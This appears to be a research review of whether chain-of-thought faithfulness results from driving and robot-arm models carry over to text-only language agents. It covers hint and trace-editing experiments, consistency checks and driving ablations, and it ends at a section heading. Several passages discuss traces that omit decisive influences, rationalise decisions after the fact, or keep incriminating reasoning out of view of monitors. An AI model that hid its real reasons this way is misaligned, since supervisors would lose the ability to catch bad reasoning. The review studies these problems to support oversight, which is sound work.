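# Do faithfulness findings from physically grounded tasks transfer to open-ended language agents?

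## Reasoning faithfulness and the tasks used to measure it

Many AI models write out a line of reasoning before they answer or act. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace, or a chain of thought. A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it, so an answer that follows a trace can draw on it. Users can get an ordinary chat model to write a trace by adding an instruction such as "Let's think step by step". *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) explains that newer reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write one without such an instruction.

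Faithfulness is the degree to which a reasoning trace reflects the process that produced the answer or action. It matters to people who supervise AI systems because a trace that gives the real reason for an action lets them spot a bad reason in time. But a trace can be useful without being faithful. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) uses the term functional reasoning for reasoning that improves performance, and treats its faithfulness as a separate matter. For example, writing a trace might help a self-driving car's model drive better even if the trace misdescribes how the model chose the manoeuvre.

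Driving and robotics are attractive for studying faithfulness because researchers can compare a model's statement about a road or a table with a record of it. But much of the practical concern is about text-only systems that grade, advise and plan.

### Language agents and vision-language-action models

Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, describe a language agent as a language model in a feedback loop with an environment. Software turns observations into text, the model chooses an action, and the result comes back as more text. The environment may be a website or a codebase. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the software that passes actions to the environment and results back to the model a "harness", and notes that self-driving cars and chess engines run in the same kind of loop. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*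 (2026) also defines an agent by its loop of perceiving, deciding, acting and adjusting, regardless of how it works internally. So a robot and a text-only assistant can both be agents, though they differ in what they act on and in how much of it anyone can check.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and an instruction and outputs movements, sometimes after writing a reasoning trace. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA to control a robot arm. The model generates a marker to begin a section of text listing the whole plan, the completed steps and the next step. A different marker then switches control to an action module, which produces continuous arm movements until the model switches back to text.

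NVIDIA's driving model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) works in a similar order. It takes images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, writes a short trace that links a driving decision to its causes in the scene, and outputs a path for roughly the next six seconds, as 64 points at ten per second. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) reproduces a prompt with instructions to give the reasoning first and the trajectory second.

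Despite that order, the movement does not have to come from the text. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) examined Alpamayo-1.5, a later version with ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Its movement module starts from random noise and refines it in ten steps into acceleration and steering values, drawing on the language model's stored representations of the images, past motion, prompt and trace. The trace can therefore shape the path, but the images can also shape it directly. The car's past motion is a likely shortcut input, meaning one that can predict the action without the trace. A car doing 50 km/h on an open road will usually be doing about 50 km/h a second later, whatever the trace contains.

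### What a simulator records

nuPlan, a widely used test bed for driving software, draws on about 1,300 hours of real driving. According to *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), its simulator holds road maps and the position, orientation and speed of the objects on them. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) adds that the data come from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore and include traffic-light states. From such records the benchmark's designers compute further facts, which *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) defines. One is how far the corners of the car stray from the drivable area. Another is the time to collision, the time before the car and another object would meet if both carried on as they were. A sentence in a trace such as "the car ahead is slowing" then becomes a comparison between two speeds. (Software labelled the objects in nuPlan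 automatically, so the record itself may contain errors.)

Robot simulators for kitchens and tabletops also provide goals that a program can check. In LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, each task file lists the objects and states the goal as formal conditions, such as one object being on another. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) shows this format and stores the exact physical state of the scene in a separate file. According to *From Reasoning to Action* (2026), a checker tests the goal conditions against the current state after every control step, and the episode ends as soon as they hold. One LIBERO task asks the robot to put a mug on a plate and a chocolate pudding to the right of the plate, and the goal conditions define what counts as "to the right of."

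Researchers use these records in two ways. In an open-loop test, they compare the model's output with recorded data, which doesn't change in response to the model's actions. In a closed-loop test, each action changes what the model sees next. A slightly wrong steering angle matters little in an open-loop test, but in a closed-loop test it can take the car into a scene that isn't in the recording.

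Even a simulator's record has gaps, which depend on what its designers included. *SafeManip* (2026) carried twenty safety rules for robot arms over to LIBERO, and fourteen gave an active signal. The other six had nothing to apply to, since LIBERO has, for instance, no raw food to cause contamination and no tap to wash at. The absence of recorded causes is a larger gap. Driving logs have no field for why a driver braked, so NVIDIA's team had annotators write the causes for *Alpamayo-R1* under a set of conventions. If a car stops behind another car at a red light, for example, annotators should cite the stopped car rather than the light. This is a sensible convention for explaining the stop, but others are possible. The team itself doubted that complete agreement about causes was a well-defined target in complex scenes.

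A verifiable task is one whose answer or steps researchers can check against a simulator, a game engine, a proof checker or a known solution. An unverifiable task has no agreed correct answer. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) gives typical examples: scoring essays and job applications from 1 to 10, or helping a user with an everyday choice such as which flight to book. If a model writes that an essay's argument is thin and gives it a four, researchers can count the paragraphs or look up a quotation, but they have no answer key for whether the argument is thin, and two experienced teachers may disagree about it.

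Mechanical checks are possible for some language-agent tasks as well as for physical ones. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) recommends such checks wherever they exist, and one of its examples is replaying the log of an agent's tool calls. If a language agent claims to have read a file, the log will show whether it opened the file. Where no mechanical check exists, the paper accepts scoring against a written rubric but advises treating it as weaker evidence.

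### The cup and the plate

One can ask four questions about a robot arm's trace that reads "the cup is left of the plate, so I reach left".

Grounding is whether the statements in a reasoning trace are true of the scene they describe. If a trace says the cup is to the left of the plate, an evaluator can check this by subtracting the objects' coordinates, which the simulator stores. The evaluator must first decide whether "left" means the robot's left or the camera's.

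A conclusion may not follow from a true observation. Suppose a robot writes, "The cup is left of the plate, so I reach left." If the cup is left of the plate but both are to the right of the robot's hand, the observation is true and the inference is bad. The simulator supplies the hand's position, but deciding that the sentence relied on an unstated assumption about that position takes judgement, which researchers often leave to another AI model. *Mind to Hand* (2025) uses such a model to check the reasoning of a two-armed robot. The model is prompted to check whether the written thought fits the image, whether the plan agrees with the thought, and whether the arm named in the plan is the only one with planned movements.

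Reasoning-action consistency is a match between the action and what the trace announces, for example whether the arm moves left when the trace says it will. The simulator records where the hand went. Wu and colleagues give an example of failure in which the text plan is to pick up the soup, but the arm picks up the cream cheese. They call this mismatch a lack of "embodied CoT faithfulness". The term can confuse readers who know the language-model literature, because it concerns whether the outcome matches the plan and leaves open whether the plan caused the outcome.

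The record of positions cannot show whether the statement caused the movement. The movement module may have located the cup from the camera image and moved the arm left without using the sentence. The trace would then be true, well argued and consistent with the movement, but it would still give a wrong account of how the arm came to move. To find out, a researcher has to intervene, for example by changing "left" to "right" throughout the trace, leaving the cup where it is and running the movement module again. If the arm still goes left, the sentence was not steering it. If the arm now goes right, changing the trace has changed the action, which demonstrates causal reliance. This test does not show which words affected the movement. "I reach left" may steer the arm while the remark about the plate has no effect, and a researcher would have to edit that remark alone to find out.

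Only this last question is about faithfulness in the strict sense. Foutter and colleagues, who check driving traces for grounding, coherence and agreement with the action, say explicitly that a model could pass every check while computing its action without using the text. They still regard passing as necessary for faithfulness. Nwadike and colleagues use the term differently, allowing that a trace may reflect what the model relied on and still be incorrect. This usage seems to fit the cup example better. If the robot misreads the image, writes "left" when the cup is on the right, and reaches left because of what it wrote, then the trace is false but faithful.

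Putting the same questions to the essay grader shows where the simulator's advantage lies.

| Question | Robot arm in a simulator | Model that grades an essay |
|---|---|---|
| Is the statement true? | Compare it with recorded positions | Mostly a matter of judgement |
| Does the conclusion follow? | Judgement, with some help from the record | Judgement |
| Does the action match the trace? | Compare it with the recorded movement | Compare the score with the text |
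| Did the trace cause the action? | Experiment | Experiment |

The grader's consistency is, if anything, easier to check than the robot's, because both the trace and the score are text. The large difference between the two settings is in the first row. Testing faithfulness requires an experiment in either setting.

### Two tests from 2023

Two groups devised such experiments for language models in 2023, and most later work builds on theirs. Turpin and colleagues used planted influences, which are irrelevant details added to a prompt to test whether they sway the answer and whether the trace mentions them. Wang and colleagues reproduce the prompts. In one version, the options in the worked examples were reordered so that (A) was always right. In the other, the user said that the answer was probably A but that they were curious what the model thought. A typical question was whether the sentence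 "LeBron James took a corner kick" is plausible (James plays basketball). Models often shifted towards the favoured option, and in their traces they typically justified the choice on other grounds, without mentioning the pattern or the remark.

Turpin and colleagues measured the effect as a fall in accuracy, which requires a known right answer. Later studies count how often the trace mentions the detail when the answer changes. That count doesn't require a right answer, so it also works on essays. Nwadike and colleagues report an argument by Zaman and Srivastava that tests which treat omission as unfaithfulness confuse whether the trace played a causal part with whether it was complete. A trace can omit an influence and still be the route by which that influence reached the answer.

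The other test alters the trace and leaves the question unchanged. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues worked mainly with a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut each trace off after each sentence in turn and asked the model to answer from the shortened trace. If the model already gave its final answer after one sentence, the remaining sentences did not change it, and the researchers call such reasoning post hoc. In a second experiment, they had another model write a mistake into one sentence, let the original model continue from there, and looked at its answer. One algebra question asked for 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. When "24%" was changed to "20%" in the trace, the model carried the error through to 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

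The results varied widely by task. The trace changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, which consists of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model did not consistently rely more on the trace in tasks where it improved accuracy more. On LogiQA, a logic test, writing a trace raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet the answers depended on the trace more than on any other task except AQuA. On HellaSwag, a text-completion task, traces lowered accuracy by almost five points, yet the answers depended on them more than on four tasks where traces helped.

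Model size also mattered. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. A plausible reason is that the larger model could often reach the answer without a trace. This is the idea behind the term "load-bearing reasoning", which means reasoning the model cannot reach its answer without. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites later work in which traces tended to be faithful when the model needed them to perform well.

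Lanham and colleagues acknowledged the main weakness of the approach, which is that they had no separate view of the model's real process to compare with the trace. If the answer stays the same after the trace is altered, that is good evidence that the altered text did not matter. A changed answer is weaker evidence for faithfulness, because it shows that the text affected the answer but not whether the text describes everything else that affected it.

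Both tests also predate reasoning models with long traces, as Duzan and Cooper Stickland note. Newer studies address the same questions with refined methods. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examines the internals of nine openly available models and finds that a model often settles on an answer at a different point from where the answer appears in the trace, most commonly because the trace continues after the answer is fixed. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) injects errors into traces, much as Lanham and colleagues did, and argues that task difficulty affects whether the trace has a causal role.

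### A rate, a mechanism or a method

Suppose a team edits a driving model's reasoning traces and finds that the planned path changes in 20% of scenes. Someone who works on language agents might want to reuse that figure, the explanation for it, or the procedure that produced it.

There is little reason to expect this measured rate to hold elsewhere. Lanham and colleagues found rates from under 10% to over 60% across eight tasks, using one model and one procedure, and all eight tasks had known answers. A rate that does not carry over from school science to algebra is unlikely to carry over from motorway driving to career advice. Following earlier literature, *Lie to Me* (2026) treats faithfulness as depending jointly on the model, the task and the structure of the trace, rather than as a fixed property of a model. Rates also depend on the measure. On the same AQuA traces, Lanham and colleagues'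 summary score, where higher means more reliance on the trace, was 0.44 for cutting the trace short and 0.52 for adding mistakes. On general-knowledge exam questions, the two scores were 0.12 and 0.21.

An explanation is a causal mechanism. In the driving example, the model might seldom need its trace because it can use the car's current speed as a shortcut. The general mechanism, in which a model leaves its trace unused when another input already reveals the answer, could also apply to language agents. This could be true even if the rates differ widely, because shortcuts may be common on the road and rare in an office task. The rates could also match while the mechanisms differ. A language agent might change its action in the same 20% of cases for an unrelated reason, such as having settled on an answer before it began to write. Evidence for a shared mechanism has to come from varying the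 supposed cause in both settings, for instance by removing the shortcut and checking whether the model relies more on its trace.

The measurement procedure can be used in a new setting even if the earlier results don't hold there. An essay grader's trace can be edited in the same way as a robot's, but an opinion about style has no recorded coordinates to compare the trace with. A method that runs in a new setting may also measure something slightly different there. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares tests that edit the written trace with tests that make the model unlearn the knowledge behind one step. It reports that the two kinds of test are related but asymmetric, based on training models to do better on one kind and checking whether they also did better on the other. Wang and colleagues describe conflicting findings about model size, with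 some studies finding larger models less faithful and others finding them more so. They attribute such contradictions partly to differences in how the studies measured faithfulness.

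## What a checkable world can and cannot reveal about reasoning

A simulator helps most when a reasoning trace is false. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a 2025 position paper by Barez, Wu and colleagues, describes a hypothetical self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the trace reads "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who believed the trace would look for the fault in the wrong place. In a simulator, they could compare the trace with the list of objects on the road and reject it immediately. Physical tasks are useful as a stand-in for open-ended ones because they expose false reports that would go unnoticed in an essay grader. The objection to using them this way concerns traces that turn out to be true.

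### Consistency checks and Proposition 1

Foutter and colleagues put into equations what a driving trace would have to do to be faithful. Their model receives an observation o (camera images and the car's own motion), writes a trace z and outputs an action a, which is a series of points for the car to pass through. The trace has three steps: z1 describes the scene, z2 justifies a move, and z3 names the move, such as "yield" or "keep lane". The probability of a given trace and action is the product of two factors:

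π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) × π(a | z, o)

The first factor covers writing the trace, and the second covers choosing the action. The second factor still contains o, so the model can choose the action from the images and ignore the text. In a fully faithful policy (a policy is the rule that turns observations into actions), each step would depend only on the step before it:

π(a, z | o) = p(z1 | o) × p(z2 | z1) × p(z3 | z2) × p(a | z3)

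Foutter and colleagues define mechanistic faithfulness by an intervention. A researcher overwrites one reasoning step, for example changing z3 from "keep lane" to "turn right", and lets the model continue. The policy is mechanistically faithful if its actions are then exactly those that follow from the new text, and the images cannot bypass the text to keep the car in its lane. Probably no practical driving model could fully meet this standard. "Keep lane" does not specify how the lane bends, so a car steered by those words alone would leave the road at the first curve. A more realistic aim is for the model to choose the manoeuvre through the text and take the geometry from the images.

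Since such interventions are hard to build into training, the team also defined checks on finished traces. A judge checks five pairs for consistency: observation and scene description, description and justification, justification and named move, named move and path, and justification and path. Each pair scores 1 if consistent and 0 if not, and the trace's score is the product of the five, so a single failure makes it zero.

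Proposition 1 states that if a policy is mechanistically faithful and the judge is perfect, every trace scores 1. The reasoning is that if each step comes only from the one before, nothing can introduce a contradiction. But the proof sketch takes for granted that the model moves sensibly from step to step. A policy that always turned left after writing "turn right" would pass the intervention test, because its text would fully control its action, yet it would fail the check between move and path. The score therefore does not show whether a failed check means that the model bypassed its trace or that it reasoned badly.

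Real judges are also imperfect. Foutter and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose verdicts matched the majority of four human annotators in roughly 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. If its disagreements were independent, all five verdicts would match the human majority for only about 56% of traces.

### A policy that passes every check

The converse of Proposition 1 fails, as Foutter and colleagues point out, and a small invented example shows why. The example has 1,000 recorded scenes from a road where fast traffic comes up behind a queue. In 300 of them, the model's car is travelling at 12 metres per second and a stopped car is 40 metres ahead. In the other 700, it is travelling at 8 metres per second and the road is clear. The policy's only rule is to brake at 3 metres per second squared if the speed reading is above 10 and otherwise hold the speed.

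A separate part of the model looks at the image and writes the trace. When there is a queue, it writes, "A stopped car is 40 metres ahead. I have to stop behind it. Brake." Otherwise it writes, "The road ahead is clear. There is no reason to slow down. Hold speed."

Every statement is true, every step follows, and the car's action matches the trace. In the braking scenes, it stops after 24 metres. All 5,000 checks pass, for a score of 100%. If a researcher overwrites the 300 braking traces with the clear-road text, the car still brakes in all 300 scenes, because the rule takes no input from the text. If the researcher instead restores the traces and changes the speed reading to 8, the car does not brake, though it is still travelling at 12. It hits the stopped car just over three seconds later, even though its trace reads "Brake".

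More varied scenes would expose this policy, since a slow car approaching a queue would fail the check between move and path. But if the text-writing part instead read the speedometer and wrote, "I am doing 12 metres per second, which is above my threshold of 10, so I brake," the trace would be true and consistent in any scene, and it would describe the real rule. Editing it would still have no effect. An accurate description of a process therefore need not be part of that process, and an editing experiment that finds no effect does not show that the description is wrong.

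### When the trace has to matter

Some tasks require a model to use its written reasoning trace. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) derives this from the transformer architecture, which nearly all leading language models use. A transformer passes information upwards through a fixed number of layers, and the result of a late layer can get back to an early one only as a written word that the model then reads. A calculation with more successive steps than the layers allow must therefore go through the trace. The paper distinguishes this necessity from a propensity to think out loud, which training could remove. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) therefore restricts its measurements to hard tasks, since on an easy task the trace may be a rationalisation added after the fact.

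*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the argument. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy any fixed-depth computation can reach on it. If someone replaces a finished trace with text that does not depend on it, such as filler, the model's accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling. Accuracy therefore falls by at least the difference between the accuracy with the trace and the ceiling.

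The test problem amounts to tracking an object through a series of rotations, with 60 possible final orientations. Small transformers trained to write down each intermediate result scored 100% with their traces and 1.5% to 1.9% without them, about what guessing would give (1.7%). Qwen3-32B, a much larger open model, received the problem in words and scored 62% on four rotations with its full trace. Without the trace, it never scored above 3%.

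The same subtraction gives a prediction for physical tasks. Suppose a driving model picks the right manoeuvre in 90% of scenes, and the images and speed reading would allow at most 88% without a trace. Erasing the trace must then lower accuracy by at least 2 points. If a text agent works out a final balance from a long list of conditional transfers with 90% accuracy, and could reach at most 20% without a trace, erasing the trace must lower accuracy by at least 70 points.

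When an image or sensor reading is enough to determine the action, the reasoning trace may have no effect on that action, but it still can. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's trace with a wrong one while leaving the image unchanged. The model's F1 score for navigation decisions, which combines precision and recall, fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. Yet models trained to output the action first and explain it afterwards performed better than models that wrote the trace first. The trace was therefore not needed for good decisions, but it strongly influenced the action when it came first.

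A model can also need its own text as memory. Suppose a robot has put a cup in the left drawer and closed it. If the model receives only the current camera image and its own earlier text, the sentence "the cup is in the left drawer" is its only record of where the cup is. Changing "left" to "right" should send the robot's hand to the wrong drawer. The same applies to a language agent whose software deletes old messages but keeps its notes.

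Whether a task needs a trace thus depends more on its structure than on whether it is physical. He and colleagues give classification and routing as examples of decisions that a single pass is expected to handle. Scoring an essay from 1 to 10 looks similar, so an essay grader may have more in common with the braking car than with the agent that tracks transfers. The theorem is about accuracy, and an essay score has no correct answer, but the theorem holds for any target. A researcher could use the score the model usually gives with its trace as the target and count how often the model still gives that score after the trace is erased, although the ceiling would still be unknown.

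The theorem holds even for a trace that no human can understand, so a necessary trace may not be readable. Korbak and colleagues expect traces to be readable because models learn from human text, but they concede that a trace could contain only harmless reasoning while the incriminating reasoning happens elsewhere.

### The dispute over explanations

Barez and colleagues argue that traces alone are not enough to explain a model's behaviour. In a revised version of their paper (2026), they set four conditions for a faithful explanation. Each step must be causally relevant, so that replacing it with its negation would change the answer. The conclusion must depend on the stated steps. The explanation must be complete, meaning that it includes every critical cause. The reasoning must be sound, although they add that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason badly.

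In the invented example, the trace about the stopped car is sound but fails the other three conditions. Testing those three requires an intervention, which many researchers skip. The revised paper used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on reasoning traces, with extra checks for high-stakes fields. It found that 14 of the 37 papers on autonomous robots treat the trace as an account of the model's computation and base central claims on it.

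Much of the paper's evidence comes from planted influences, especially hints about the answer. In one such study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an incomplete trace can still be faithful. They first reproduced the usual result on three small open models, where at least 80% of traces did not mention a hint that had changed the answer. When they replaced those traces with an ellipsis, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one, so a fair share of the traces had been contributing to the answer.

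They also measured how much of a hint's effect passed through the model's written trace. The direct effect is the rise in the hinted answer's probability when the model sees the hint but keeps the trace it wrote without it. The indirect effect is the rise when the model doesn't see the hint but receives the trace it wrote with it. With a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, the indirect effect was statistically distinguishable from zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the traces did not mention the hint. When the prompt's metadata gave the answer away, most of the effect generally bypassed the trace, but when black squares marked the favoured option, most of it went through the trace.

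The automatic judge of whether a trace mentioned the hint was poor, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. The ellipsis results still held in the subset of traces that contained no hint-related words.

This is convincing evidence of causal reliance, and it shows that a trace can carry an influence without naming it. But a supervisor reading such a trace would not learn that the professor's opinion had changed the answer. The revised Oxford paper accepts that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness and that a trace need not report every internal computation. It still requires a trace to report the causally important factors, and a hint that flips the answer is surely one. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether to call such an omission unfaithful. Foutter and colleagues' five checks would not settle it, because a trace can pass all of them while leaving out a decisive cause.

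### Differences that could bias a comparison

Suppose researchers measure how often editing a driving model's reasoning trace changes its action, then use that rate as a forecast for a text-only agent. Several differences between the two systems would bias the forecast, some upward and some downward.

Robot and driving models usually learn their traces from annotated demonstrations, in which a person or another model looks at a recorded action and writes a reason for it. A model can learn to reproduce such text without using it to act. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) compiled annotated traces for 978,743 robot trajectories and used them to train a model that acts without writing a trace. The model succeeded on 86.9% of tasks in LIBERO-Plus, a more varied version of LIBERO. One possible explanation, from *Training Strategies for Efficient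 Embodied Reasoning* (2025), is that predicting the trace during training teaches the model to represent useful features of the scene. If so, a gain from training on traces would overstate how much the model relies on them when it acts.

Text-only reasoning models, by contrast, are typically trained with reinforcement learning that rewards the final answer, which favours traces that help to reach it. This difference alone would make editing experiments on physical models understate how much text agents rely on their traces. The experiments might also overstate how readable those traces are, since Korbak and colleagues warn that such training can pull traces away from ordinary English. However, some driving models also receive reinforcement learning, so the two groups are not fully distinct. Foutter and colleagues had an annotator compare traces from 200 driving samples and found that this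 training often improved the path even where the trace was no better or had got worse.

The form of the output also matters. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure the longest computation a model can do between readable points, such as the written words of an ordinary language model. A driving model like Alpamayo refines its path ten times after the last word, which leaves it more room to work out the action without the text. A driving result would therefore again be too low as a forecast of faithfulness in language agents.

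Changes are also harder to count in movements than in grades. A grade either stays the same or changes, but almost any edit may shift a driving path by a few centimetres. Counting every shift would inflate the driving figure, while counting only new manoeuvres would miss smaller effects.

The content of robot traces raises the forecast of how much language agents rely on their stated reasoning. In one test in *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation*, a model without traces succeeded on 19.0% of tasks. Adding descriptions of the arm's movement raised this by 4.1 percentage points, while adding statements of the goal lowered it by 1.2. If the useful text is close to a motor command, editing it may well move the arm, but that is weak evidence of whether an agent relies on the reasons it gives for choosing a flight.

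Shortcut inputs, such as the car's current speed, lower the figure measured in driving tasks. A forecast for a text agent based on that figure would then be too low, unless the text agent also has a shortcut, which could be a user's stated opinion of an essay.

Model size works in the other direction. The robot model above is built on a language model with four billion parameters, and many text agents run on far larger ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper limits on unreadable computation for Google's Gemma 3 models, which rise from 4,490 successive operations at one billion parameters to 11,662 at 27 billion. A small robot model may need its trace for a step that a larger model can do internally, in which case its result would overstate how much the larger model relies on its trace for the same task. Consistent with this, Lin and colleagues found that traces helped weaker driving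 and robot models but were neutral or harmful for stronger ones.

Larger models do not necessarily depend less on their traces, however. When He and colleagues erased the traces of four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics problems, the largest was still the most accurate, at 33%. But the larger models had also solved more problems with their traces, so all four lost a similar amount, between 52 and 60 points.

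## Experiments that take away the reasoning or the inputs

Erasing a finished reasoning trace lowered language models' scores on competition mathematics by more than fifty points. In similar tests on driving models and robot arms, performance usually falls much less and sometimes does not fall at all.

Researchers remove reasoning in two ways. Some train a second model that never writes a trace and compare it with one that does. If both perform equally well, a model can learn the task without traces, but the model that writes them may still be using them. Others stop a trained model from writing a trace. This tests whether that model depends on its trace, but an empty trace may be unlike anything in its training, so a fall in performance may come from the unfamiliar input rather than from the missing reasoning.

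### Driving without reasoning or images

In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), Song, Huai and colleagues built DriveMind, a driving dataset from which they could withhold one kind of information at a time. It has about 50,000 samples from nuPlan's recordings of human driving and covers 61 types of scenario. Each sample gives the model pictures from eight cameras, all taken at one moment, and text listing the car's current velocity, its positions and velocities over the past three seconds, and the next stretch of its route. The model learns to write a reasoning trace about lanes, lights and other road users that ends with a driving decision, and then to predict the human driver's path over the next three seconds.

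The team trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with seven billion parameters, on versions of the data with different parts missing. They then tested each copy on 200 scenarios from each of 14 types in nuPlan's closed-loop simulator, where the other road users replay their recorded movements. A scenario scores zero if the car causes a serious collision, leaves the road or makes almost no progress. Otherwise the score, out of 100, combines progress, comfort, speed-limit compliance and similar measures.

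| What the model had | Closed-loop score at three seconds |
|---|---|
| Reasoning, images, speed, history and route | 92.4 |
| The same without reasoning | 92.6 |
| Speed, history and route only | 92.5 |
| Reasoning, images, speed and route | 87.9 |
| Reasoning, images and route | 81.3 |
| Reasoning and images only | 79.2 |

So a model with no pictures of the road drove as well as one with eight cameras and a written analysis of the scene. The same held in hard scenarios such as turns and lane changes, where the scores were 88.8 without images or reasoning and 88.6 with both. A second base model, LLaVA-1.6, did slightly better without images and reasoning (92.9) than with them (91.3).

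These comparisons involve separately trained models, so they don't show whether a model uses the trace it writes. To test this, Song and colleagues replaced the driving decision at the end of each trace with an incompatible one from another scenario, then had the model generate the path from there. The closed-loop score was 92.2, compared with 92.4 with the original decisions. If the paths had followed the wrong decisions, the score should have dropped sharply.

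Another test mirrored the sideways motion in the car's history, so a car that had been drifting left appeared to have been drifting right. The planned manoeuvre reversed direction. In every sample the team inspected by hand, the trace still contained correct reasoning for the original turn, but the planned path went the other way. This is the most convincing result in the study because the path followed the history when the history and the text conflicted.

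The speed-perturbation probe adds a false sideways component to the velocity reading. For a car moving forward at 10 metres per second, a setting of 0.1 adds 1 metre per second sideways, so a planner that followed the reading would be 3 metres off course after three seconds. Across 300 scenarios at this setting, the planned endpoint moved by 5.9 metres on average, about 2.2 times the distance expected from the false reading. At a setting of 0.02, it moved exactly the expected distance. GPT-4o, a large commercial model with no training on DriveMind, also overreacted, moving its endpoint 1.35 times the expected distance. A setting of 0.1 corresponds to a car sliding at almost six degrees to its heading, which is unusual on a straight road, although the team describes such changes as minor.

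The attention analysis is weaker evidence. Attention weights control how much a model draws on each earlier piece of its input and output as it writes the next one. While the model wrote the path, 27% of the attention in the final layer went to the speed, history and route text, 19% to the reasoning trace and under 2% to the images. The team concluded that planning is almost entirely disconnected from reasoning. But the trace received more attention than the speed, history and route text in the early layers (17% against 12%) and the middle layers (21% against 18%). Attention weights also don't show whether a piece of text changed the output, which the replaced-decision test examines directly.

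### How far the driving result goes

Song and colleagues propose that the reasoning is a by-product of training rather than a cause of the plan, and they call this disconnect between reasoning and plan fundamental to current training methods. Their evidence supports the by-product claim for these models on this task, but the claim about training methods is much broader.

Simple extrapolation can come close to a car's actual motion over three seconds, as one of the team's own samples shows. A car is moving at 3.7 metres per second around what looks like a hotel drop-off loop. Over the past three seconds its sideways velocity has gone from −1.27 to −0.85, −0.45 and −0.10 metres per second. Continuing the average change gives 0.29, 0.68 and 1.07 for the next three seconds, and the human driver's values were 0.28, 0.63 and 0.87. The sample's trace discusses two cars, a pickup truck and a pedestrian,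 and ends with the conclusion that none of them matters.

Earlier studies found that models can easily solve open-loop driving tests from the car's own motion. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) reviews those studies and points out that they don't settle whether a model failed to detect a hazard or detected it without acting on it. The recorded motion can also contain the effects of a hazard. A driver approaching a red light is often already slowing down, so a model can continue the braking without detecting the light.

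A planner can reasonably use its speed reading, as human drivers do, because pictures taken at a single moment do not show how fast a car is moving. Reasoning about those pictures could not fully restore the information lost when the readings are withheld. The fall from 92.4 to 79.2 therefore measures the value of the readings, and it would probably occur even in a model that reasoned well. The overreaction to a false reading is more worrying, because a good planner would check the reading against the images and the history.

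The study also had no Qwen model that received images without readings or reasoning. Including one would have best tested whether the shortcut displaced the reasoning, because it would have directly measured how much traces help once the shortcut is gone. The nearest substitute is OmniDrive, a different driving model that the team trained on separate questions about the scene instead of connected reasoning. Without the readings, it scored 79.7, about the same as the reasoning model's 79.2. That suggests the traces added little even without the readings, though the two models differ in other ways. In *CausalDriveBench* (2026), contradictory reasons began to affect one driving model's path when researchers hid the images, and affected it more when they also hid the motion history. The contradictory reasons never affected Alpamayo-1.5's path.

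The origin of the training traces further limits the conclusion. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote them after being given the human driver's future path, so they are after-the-fact accounts. Its instructions included the line "While the future trajectory is known, your tone should remain predictive". Human reviewers checked about 5,000 traces for accurate reasoning that agreed with the path, and sent back only two. That check can't show what made the driver turn or brake. As with other annotated demonstrations, a model can learn to reproduce the text without using it.

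However, the traces could also have helped the model, because GPT-4.1 had seen the future path and included hints about it, for example that the car would shift left and slow down. The model still relied on the readings, perhaps because a list of velocities predicts a path more precisely than a phrase such as "gentle left curve".

The team tried to restore the link with reinforcement learning, rewarding paths close to the human driver's and a correctly formatted trace. The score fell slightly, to 91.7. This is unsurprising, because the model earned the same reward for an accurate path whether it used the trace or the speed reading. A further reward for mentioning the relevant lights, signs and road users also made little difference, and the false sideways reading still moved the endpoint by 5.8 metres.

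When the team applied reinforcement learning directly to the untrained model, its closed-loop score was 84.5 with the readings and 55.4 without them. The team describes the result without readings as worse than no training at all. The open-loop score was lower than the untrained model's (27.8 against 31.5), but the closed-loop score was higher (55.4 against 37.0).

### Robot arms: help in training and help in acting

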